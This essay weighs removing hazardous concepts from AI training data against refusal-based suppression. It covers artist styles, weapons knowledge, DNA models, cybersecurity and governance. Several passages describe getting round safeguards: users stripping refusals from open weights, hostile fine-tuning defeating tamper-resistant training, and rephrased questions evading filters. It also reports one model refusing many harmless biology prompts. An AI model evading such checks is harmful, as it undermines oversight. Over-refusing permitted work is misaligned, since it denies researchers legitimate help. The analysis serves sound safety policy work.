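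With licensed data, the developer has to ask permission first, instead of the artist having to object. In 2023, Getty launched an image generator trained only on its own licensed stock library. This avoids the first infringement in the table, and contributors can receive a share of the income. Characters can still appear in the data, because someone in a stock photograph may be wearing a Mickey Mouse T-shirt. Also, some licences don't cover training. Getty's June 2026 agreement with OpenAI is for displaying pictures, and in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, Gould (2026) asks what such deals mean for the fair treatment of artists.

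Blocking names is the quickest of the three. OpenAI designed DALL-E 3 to decline requests for the style of a living artist. In March 2025, when users of its next image generator filled social media with pictures that looked like Studio Ghibli films, the company said that it still blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed the broader styles of studios. That distinction is thin, because Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and shaped much of its look, is alive. Still, blocking names works better for styles than for characters, because two ordinary words can produce an image of Mario without his name, while few users could describe a little-known illustrator's style well enough to reproduce it.

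On a closed service, blocking living artists' names removes the easiest way to use the model in place of those artists, without changing its general knowledge of art. Famous characters also require a filter that checks the finished picture. For a developer who publishes the weights, the closest equivalent to a name block is removing living artists' names from the training captions. This wouldn't satisfy an artist who objects to the training itself, and anyone with two dozen of her paintings could train the model to imitate her style again.

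## How much weapons knowledge should a model lack?

An illustrator may lose some commissions if a model imitates their style. Help with a biological weapon could lead to thousands of deaths, so a developer can justify giving up far more of a model's useful abilities to prevent it. But most of what a model produces about weapons does not help anyone make one.

### Showing a weapon and making one

Guns, missiles and mushroom clouds are common in war films, news reports, history books and video games. A picture of a missile doesn't help anyone build one, and a model that couldn't draw missiles would be useless to a war reporter or a game designer. A realistic fake image of an explosion in a real city can do harm by deceiving people, so the remedies are much the same as for fake videos of politicians.

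Working instructions are different because they can give someone an ability they lacked. The case for removing them is strongest for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, where one successful attack could kill many people and some of the necessary knowledge is hard to find. It is weaker for ordinary firearms, since books and websites already explain in detail how they work. Labelled technical diagrams can also instruct people, so an image service that draws accurate ones needs some of the same controls as a chatbot.

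Software often fails to distinguish discussing a weapon from helping to make one. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were only about current events. A second program, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. A filter on training data usually assesses each document alone, so it could easily discard histories of arms control along with instructions for making weapons.

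### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic has tested such a filter on its own training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of finding harmful text about these four kinds of weapon. They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had a language model write harmless and harmful examples. They scored each classifier by

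$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which is 1 for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored 0.96 but cost too much to run on the whole training set. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94.

When the two were combined, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data, even though the combination should have worked at least as well as the small model alone. The researchers suspect that the artificial examples differed too much from real web pages. A developer therefore can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to train a model to find out what the filter does.

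With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

The other two thirds remained. Scores on ordinary biology and chemistry, general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. This is good evidence that a cautious filter does little harm to other abilities, but this filter achieved much less than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which lowered scores on one version of the test to chance. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what the filter had removed.

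Outsiders know little about how far companies filter the models they release. Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI and co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Anthropic has visibly relied on suppression in its recent releases. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two are a single model, as the previous pair were, so any biology knowledge in Mythos 5.1's weights is also in Fable 5.1's.

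### What OpenAI did before publishing weights

OpenAI could not rely on filters outside the model for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. The *gpt-oss* model card says the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

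OpenAI then assumed that somebody would remove the refusals. Its researchers trained a copy of the larger model to comply with every request and to be as capable as possible in biology, imitating an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. On OpenAI's biology tests, this copy beat the closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the copy did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open model, with web access.

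Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add only slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models. They had not given the rival models the same extra training, so if anything they overstated what gpt-oss added. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined how OpenAI ran the study, but not whether the company should publish the weights. The argument that a release adds little is weaker when many developers use it, because a dozen releases that each add a little to the one before could together add a lot.

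The filtering itself had no visible effect. OpenAI's o4-mini has similar general abilities to gpt-oss, and OpenAI had not halved o4-mini's biology data. If halving the data worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology than o4-mini. But after similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss's biology results were in line with its general ability.

This is weak evidence against thorough filtering. If five documents state a fact and the developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all five is only $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If OpenAI also used GPT-4o's filters for o4-mini, the comparison tested only the halving.

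### Models that read DNA and proteins

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of words. Evo 2 trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). It can predict the effects of mutations and propose new sequences. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the published model would not help people design human viruses. EvolutionaryScale removed viral data from the open version of its protein model, ESM3, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins.

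This kind of filtering has an advantage over filtering text because scientists normally store a sequence with the name of the organism it came from. The filter can look for that name instead of judging whether a passage is dangerous.

The loss was large. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared Evo 2's ranking of mutations in human viruses with rankings from laboratory experiments. Evo 2 averaged 0.034 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* reports that the model produced only random DNA when its developers prompted it for human viruses. ESM3 also became noticeably worse on tests involving viruses.

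A closely related ability survived, however. Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two models that had not trained on human viruses to design new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 worked, and they killed *E. coli*, including strains resistant to the natural virus used as a template (Kovac, 2026, *AI just created a virus not found in nature and scientists are worried*). Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Evo 2 is much less useful to a vaccine researcher who wants to predict how a human virus will change.

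Wei and colleagues found that people with access to the weights could partly undo the exclusion and recover some of the missing ability.

### Restricting the data itself

Leaving data out of a model's training has less effect if everyone else can still obtain it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels". The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay open. The second covers the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The third covers the properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, the fourth those of viruses likely to infect people, and the fifth those of variants more dangerous than the natural ones.

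The restrictions would apply to newly created data. For the most sensitive levels of data, researchers would send their programs to a secure computing centre and take away only results that the centre had checked. Health researchers in England already work with patient records in a similar way. The weights of any model trained there on the most hazardous data would have to stay in the centre.

Bloomfield and colleagues think such controls could make it safer to publish models openly, because the missing data would be harder to get. They acknowledge that their levels assume a model's abilities depend closely on the kind of data it was trained on. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, and if others can generalise that well, the levels will need redrawing.

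*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit NTI, applies tiers to the models themselves and sets out criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways to verify it. Jaime Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, says it is still unclear whether limits on data should cover only human pathogens or a much broader range of biology. Broad limits would hinder more research, but narrow ones might leave enough open data for a model to learn the same things.

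Timing is another difficulty. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. But scientists most need to share data before they know how significant an outbreak is, so the exemption would have to start automatically or on very little evidence.

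### How large is the danger?

The best direct evidence on novices is reassuring, though limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet group (about 7%) completed the core set of tasks.

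The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a drop) to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

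Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model at CB-1 could help people make known weapons, while one at CB-2 could help a well-resourced team create new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic was less sure about Mythos 5, an earlier model. Its *Claude Fable 5* card called the same decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

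In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. The evidence behind these decisions depends heavily on human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had relied mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and judged its strategic judgement, ideas and technical advice too poor.

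The trial and the thresholds are compatible. A novice may fail for lack of practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily supply, while a trained team may lack only some rare expertise. A data filter seems more likely to help against known weapons, because making them depends partly on facts that are already written down. It would do less against new weapons. Mythos 5.1 stayed below CB-2 mainly because of poor judgement and weak ideas, and a model could improve both by learning more ordinary science.

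### Doctors, vaccine researchers and inspectors

People who protect others from these weapons need different information from people who make them. A doctor has to recognise and treat nerve-agent poisoning but doesn't need to know how to make the agent, so a precise filter could keep almost everything the doctor uses. *Deep Ignorance*'s keyword list was not that precise, since it included "inactivated vaccine". Rathi and Radford's method of filtering single tokens might keep more of the medical text, though they have not tested it on weapons.

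Vaccine researchers have a harder problem, because they ask some of the same questions an attacker would, as in Wybitul's example about a virus's surface proteins. A weapons inspector's questions overlap even more with an attacker's, because the inspector has to recognise a hidden production site. But there are few inspectors, and their employers can vet them, so a separate restricted model would serve them better than leaving the knowledge in a model anyone can download.

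SecureBio's BioTIER test uses a similar division. Experts wrote 542 prompts and sorted them into three groups: a small set of topics that models should restrict, topics that only verified researchers should be able to discuss, and ordinary or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. For an open-weight model, the first group is the natural target for removal. The second is harder to handle because a developer who publishes the weights can't check who is a researcher.

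Suppression can also keep legitimate users, such as biologists, from getting answers to harmless questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the test's harmless prompts in October and 57% in early November. Most other models' scores barely changed over the month.

A closed service also has to keep its filters on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic left them off for exchanges with contractors for eleven months. A model that lacked the knowledge would have been safer in those conversations. Developers therefore have a reason to remove the most dangerous and least useful material even from a closed model, if they can filter it out without losing much else.

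### Looking it up or working it out

Critics of filtering object that a strong model doesn't need to remember a fact to use it, because it can search the web or reason from the chemistry and biology it still knows. The people who invented today's weapons had no instructions, so in principle a sufficiently capable model could also work out how to make them. A developer would then have to monitor the model's searches and reasoning anyway, and if the monitoring worked, filtering would be unnecessary.

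The first half of this objection has good support. OpenAI's researchers found that web browsing substantially improves a model's results on tests of biological risk, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions when given the relevant abstract.

Searching helps less with rare details, because a model that has never encountered a problem may not search for the right thing. Reasoning helps less with exact details, because some quantities come only from experiments and the model has no laboratory result to correct a wrong guess. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that experts seldom write down, such as a baker's sense of when dough has risen enough, so a search won't find much of it in any one place.

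A model might still pick up some tacit knowledge in pretraining, from remarks scattered across thousands of documents. The altered gpt-oss did well on written questions about tacit biological knowledge but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. A filter could remove many of the scattered remarks, and a web search would not easily gather them again. But most of them probably concern ordinary laboratory work, so removing them would also make the model less useful to biologists.

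The second half of the objection depends on monitoring working nearly every time. Nobody can rely on monitoring for open-weight models, and it sometimes fails even on a closed service. Filtering makes those failures less dangerous. But filtering will probably become less valuable as models get better at long searches and at combining what they find, so a developer should test a filtered model both with and without web access.

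### Why cybersecurity is different

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both have to find flaws in software before they can exploit or repair them. Thoroughly removing that skill from a model would also remove much of its ability to program, which is one of the main things people pay for.

Developers can still avoid adding to the skill. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness at cyberattacks partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. This measure is limited, since by September Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test that Anthropic reported.

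Training a model to tell attackers from defenders is hard too. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its service, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

Defenders gain more from wide access in cybersecurity than in biology. Once a company finds and fixes a software flaw, it can send the fix to millions of computers within days. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop, and millions of people then have to receive it. If developers removed their models' ability to find flaws, the flaws would remain in the software, and attackers could look for them with any model that still had the ability. Access rules like those for Mythos 5 suit cybersecurity better than removal because they leave approved defenders with the full ability.

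## How can a developer decide between removal and refusal?

Filtering suits instructions for biological weapons much better than it suits the skill of finding software flaws, though both are dangerous. A developer can work through seven questions to judge how well filtering suits other concepts.

1. Does anyone have a legitimate use for it? Almost nobody does for CSAM, while historians and game designers need pictures of missiles. If nobody does, the only cost of removal is the damage to other abilities.
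2. How grave is the harm, and can anyone undo it? A court can award damages for an unlicensed Darth Vader T-shirt. Nobody can recall an intimate picture that classmates have already copied.
3. Is it knowledge, a propensity or a combination? Filtering works best on exact knowledge. For a propensity such as abusiveness, the developer should usually keep some examples and train the model to reject them. Preventing a combination means removing a whole ingredient, along with that ingredient's legitimate uses.
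4. Can a program find it and separate it from its neighbours at a tolerable cost? Creţu and colleagues' best detector of children also flagged many pictures without any, and Wang and colleagues found that erasing dogs can destroy almost every neighbouring concept.
5. Will the weights be open? If so, users can switch off outside filters and cheaply undo refusal training.
6. Does the law ask for inability or for safeguards? It mostly asks for safeguards, as the EU's ban on systems that produce CSAM and NCII does. The main exception is the Munich court's view that a model's weights can contain a copy of a song.
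7. Must the model recognise the content in order to moderate it? A company that wants its language model to spot abuse can't leave all abuse out of the training data. An image generator has less need to recognise anything, because a separate program can check its pictures.

A developer can often decide after the first few questions. For example, pictures of missiles do so little harm that the developer can stop at the second question. However, a clear legal duty overrides the earlier answers.

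### Weighing harm against loss

When the answers conflict, a simple rule can help. The developer should remove the concept if

$$(q_s - q_r)\,H > V + C$$

$q_s$ is the chance that someone misuses the concept when the developer only suppresses it, and $q_r$ is the chance after removal. $H$ is the harm from that misuse, $V$ is the value of the legitimate use that removal prevents, and $C$ is the collateral loss. The left side is the expected harm that removal prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. $H$, $V$ and $C$ need a common unit, such as money or an arbitrary scale.

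$V$ covers only uses that suppression would have allowed. If a filter would have refused the satirist anyway, removal takes nothing more from him.

The numbers below are invented, with $H = 1{,}000$ throughout.

| Case | $q_s$ | $q_r$ | Harm prevented | $V + C$ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10 | 30 | Suppress |
| Open weights | 0.60 | 0.10 | 500 | 30 | Remove |
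| Open weights, leaky removal | 0.60 | 0.58 | 20 | 30 | Suppress |

In the closed case, even perfect removal would prevent only $0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$ units of harm, which is less than it costs. A developer can check this without knowing anything about removal methods.

In the open case, removal is worthwhile as long as $q_r$ stays below 0.57, so even a fairly leaky method can be worth using. But it is hard to know how leaky a method is. Casper and colleagues note that papers on tamper-resistant training often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams test such methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps. A developer should therefore use an estimate of $q_r$ from someone who did not design the removal method.

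When estimating these chances, a developer should also leave out misuse that would have happened anyway. If 95% of the people whom removal stops would use another model instead, the 500 units in the open case shrink to 25, and removal is no longer worthwhile. This is roughly what happened when Stable Diffusion 2 was released without explicit images and people who wanted them kept using version 1. But if every developer reasons this way, none will remove the concept.

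The rule compares two ways of releasing a model but does not determine whether to publish the weights at all. An open model with the concept removed still carries a loss of $0.10 \times 1{,}000 + 30 = 130$ units, compared with 20 for a closed model with suppression. Publishing the weights makes sense only if openness brings at least 110 units of benefit, for instance through independent research.

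### Where the rule strains

Real estimates are rarely as exact as 0.02. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commits developers of the most advanced models to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but allows ranges or even words such as "moderate". Ranges reflect uncertainty better, but they may not settle the question. If $q_s$ for the closed model lies between 0.01 and 0.05, a perfect removal prevents between 10 and 50 units of harm, and the loss of 30 units it causes falls in the middle of that range.

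When the possible harm is catastrophic, the decision can depend entirely on a guess about how much removal lowers the chance of misuse. Suppose $H$ is a million. If removal lowers that chance by one in 10,000, it prevents 100 units of harm, which outweighs a loss of 30. If it lowers the chance by only one in 100,000, it prevents 10 units and isn't worth that loss. No existing test can distinguish between these two reductions, and a developer who always assumes the larger one could justify removing most of chemistry from the model.

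For such harms, it makes more sense to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then choose the least burdensome option that stays within that limit. The Code takes this approach by having developers define risk tiers in advance, add a safety margin for problems such as people bypassing safeguards, and proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The limit is still partly a guess, but it prevents many small conveniences from adding up to outweigh a disaster.

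Rights cause a different problem, because the rule adds up gains and losses across people. Suppose an ability gives 100,000 users 0.01 units of benefit each, or 1,000 in total, and a sexual deepfake made with it would do one woman 500 units of harm. Under the rule, the developer would keep the ability even if the deepfake were certain. Yet her claim not to be shown that way doesn't depend on how many other people benefit. Satirists, who are too few to make $V$ large, also have a claim that doesn't depend on numbers. It is better to treat both claims as limits on what the developer may do, and to use the rule only to choose within those limits.

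The rule also doesn't account for which mistakes a developer can correct. A developer who regrets publishing a filtered model can publish a fuller one later, but nobody can withdraw an unfiltered model that people have already downloaded. This is a reason to remove the concept from an open model when the numbers are close. The developer of a closed service can start with suppression and switch to removal later.

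### The four categories

The table applies the questions to the four categories, dividing each where the answers differ.

| Concept | Open weights | Closed weights | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Remove known CSAM and explicit adult images from the training data | Remove known CSAM and block requests and outputs | No legitimate public use, but a model can combine common ingredients |
| Intimate images of real adults | Remove explicit photographs and videos | Refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs | A picture does not show whether its subject consented |
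| Public figures | Keep, and mark outputs as generated | Keep caricature, and restrict realistic fakes | Satire, news and history need a likeness |
| Private people | Remove their names from captions | Check consent before animating a face | Their names have little public use, and users can supply photographs |
| Artists' styles | Keep, but remove living artists' names from captions | Block living artists' names | Artists share styles, and a couple of dozen paintings can restore one |
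| Copyrighted characters | Usually keep, unless a court or licence forbids it | Check finished pictures | Parody needs the character, and ordinary words can produce it |
| Memorised songs and pictures | Remove duplicates and unlicensed copies | The same, with an output filter | The weights may count as a copy |
| Pictures of weapons | Keep | Keep | They rarely help anyone build one |
| Instructions for weapons of mass destruction | Remove the rarest and most dangerous details | Suppress, and remove material that few people need | The harm is extreme and the knowledge is exact |
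| Finding software flaws | Avoid training that adds to the skill, or don't publish | Give vetted defenders full access | Defenders need the same skill as attackers |

The most doubtful entry is removing explicit adult images from open models, because this takes lawful uses away from artists and performers. Before the EU adopted its ban, the digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that any such law must exempt depictions of nudity that show no real person or that everyone shown has agreed to. That is a good argument about what the law should punish, but a developer may still decline to supply an ability that the law permits.

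Marking pictures of public figures is hard to put into practice. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the EU now requires machine-readable marks even from generative systems that were on the market before August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. But *Safety by Design* (2025), a progress report from the child-protection non-profit Thorn, put the use of such marks in open-source releases at nearly zero.

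### Options in between

A developer can also remove only part of a concept. The best option is the one with the smallest $qH + V + C$, where $q$ is the chance of misuse under that option. Suppose, in the open case, that a partial filter removes explicit photographs but keeps paintings and medical drawings, and that this leaves a 0.20 chance of misuse and loses 10 units of use and ability.

| Option for open weights | Total cost if $H = 1{,}000$ | Total cost if $H = 100$ |
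|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 600 | 60 |
| Partial filter | 210 | 30 |
| Full removal | 130 | 40 |

Full removal is best when the harm is severe, and the partial filter is best when it is moderate.

A developer can instead lower $V$ by removing the subject from the general model and giving a separate specialist model that has it to users such as a hospital or a weapons inspectorate. Training a second model is expensive, though the removable modules that Roland and colleagues built could supply both versions from one training run. Offering a specialist model works only where somebody can identify the legitimate users, and there is no register of parodists, for example.

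In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually before publishing the weights, so that it can observe misuse while there is still time to change the safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers could let early users fine-tune the model on the company's own servers, with few limits on the data, to see what people do with it. Such a trial will reveal careless misuse better than planned misuse, because a malicious user who expects the weights to be published soon has reason to wait.

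Technical forms of partial release are less mature. A developer can keep part of the network on its own servers so that nobody can run the model without access to those servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encryption that lets people run a model without reading its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters.

Developers can also combine removal and refusal. A closed service can remove the most dangerous biology from its model and still have the model refuse questions about the rest. A second safeguard helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. A request filter and a refusal-trained model may both miss the same disguised question, but rephrasing a question can't draw out knowledge the model lacks.

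### Existing guidance

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commission's Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists data filtering, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and staged access as examples of safeguards, without ranking them. Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning well enough for the way the developer plans to release the model. Refusal training that is adequate on a closed service would probably fail this standard in an open model, so the Code gives developers who release open weights a reason to choose removal, though it doesn't require it.

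The Code also encourages targeted methods, such as those that lower biosecurity risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine. Its copyright chapter covers training data and outputs. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers must make reasonable efforts to keep their web crawlers off sites that courts or public authorities recognise as persistent infringers. They must also take "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against reproducing protected training content. An output filter could satisfy the second duty, though it would not satisfy the Munich court.

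Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face, recommends that every developer remove CSAM from its training data. It recommends that developers of open models also try to keep images of children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content. For closed services, it recommends checking requests and outputs, since their operators can see them.

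Exempting closed services from the rule about children and adult content fits the arithmetic above, but it assumes that the company runs its filters properly and that nobody steals the weights. Grok has undressed people in photographs, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption. Thorn made no such exception in its 2025 report. It urged more companies to address the risk that models combine innocent pictures of children with adult material, and warned that general filters for adult content can miss CSAM.

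Companies apply the advice differently, by their own accounts, which Portnoff and Simpson (2025) collected for Thorn in *Safety by Design* without auditing them. Mistral AI, a French developer, said that it removes all nudity from its training images, partly to spare its staff from looking at it, but did not disclose how accurate its classifiers are. Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios, separates sexual content from pictures of children. It reported about 95% accuracy in detecting sexual content and lower accuracy in estimating age. Anthropic said that it applies a general filter for sexual content to images collected from the web, though it releases no model that makes images. IEEE, an engineering association, has been drafting recommended practice on child safety for open and closed models, which may narrow these differences.

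Casper and colleagues' survey covers only safeguards that users of an open model can't trivially disable, so it leaves out filters on requests and outputs. It finds the best evidence for filtering whole technical fields out of the training data, and less for filtering out propensities such as toxicity. The three documents therefore agree that publishing the weights strengthens the case for removal. None explains how much legitimate use a developer should be willing to give up to remove a concept.

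### Who should decide what a model can know?

Somebody still has to set $V$ and $H$, at present usually a few employees of a private company, and critics can fairly object that nobody elected them. When hundreds of millions of people use a model to learn about the world, removing a subject from it resembles removing a book from every library at once. With refusal, users at least know that a rule exists, so they can complain or go elsewhere. If the subject was removed, a user who gets a vague answer about a historical event can't tell whether the developer filtered it out or the model learned it badly.

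Deliberately searching for a subject and deleting it needs more justification than failing to collect it, even though every training set is a selection and developers can't avoid deciding what to include. Developers can defend removal better if they disclose their filters. A developer could publish which subjects and how much text it removed, and how often the filter was wrong, without publishing a list of terms that would help someone find the missing material.

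Few developers describe their safety filtering in detail. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, and only one of those had a separate section on it. The researchers point out that developers of the other four may still have filtered their data. Users therefore can't tell from the documentation what is missing. Under the Code, developers tell the EU's AI Office what safeguards they use and which topics their models should refuse, so a regulator can examine details that would be unsafe to publish.

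Outsiders need to check a developer's disclosures because the developer may not be honest. Cryptographic methods may one day prove that a developer left certain data out, but they require too much computation for models trained on trillions of tokens. Testing is more practical. The Code calls for independent evaluators to get free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can use that version to distinguish removal from suppression, because a model without refusal training that still can't answer probably lacks the knowledge.

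Evaluators would also publish more freely under the Code, since developers agree not to retaliate and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. But these evaluators look for dangerous abilities, and nobody is responsible for checking whether a filter also removed the history of arms control or a minority's writing. Reviewers could check for this with the same access.

Another reply is that people can choose among many models. If one company filters out a subject, a rival may keep it, and anyone can add it back to an open model. This is a good answer for history, politics and art, where several imperfect models together leave fewer gaps than one, but not for weapons, because an attacker can use the least careful developer's model. Models may also differ less than they seem to. Thorn proposes a shared collection of cleaned training data, so that developers of open models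 don't all have to review the same material. That would save money and spare reviewers distress, but it would copy one group's mistakes into every model trained on the collection.

The objection is therefore strongest when people reasonably disagree about a subject's value, and weakest when almost nobody has a use for it. A company can justifiably decide on its own to remove CSAM or the rarest details of a weapon. For nudity, public figures and parody, legislators should decide which outcomes are unacceptable and let developers choose how to prevent them. If a developer goes further than the law requires and removes something contested, it should publicly explain to users what it removed.
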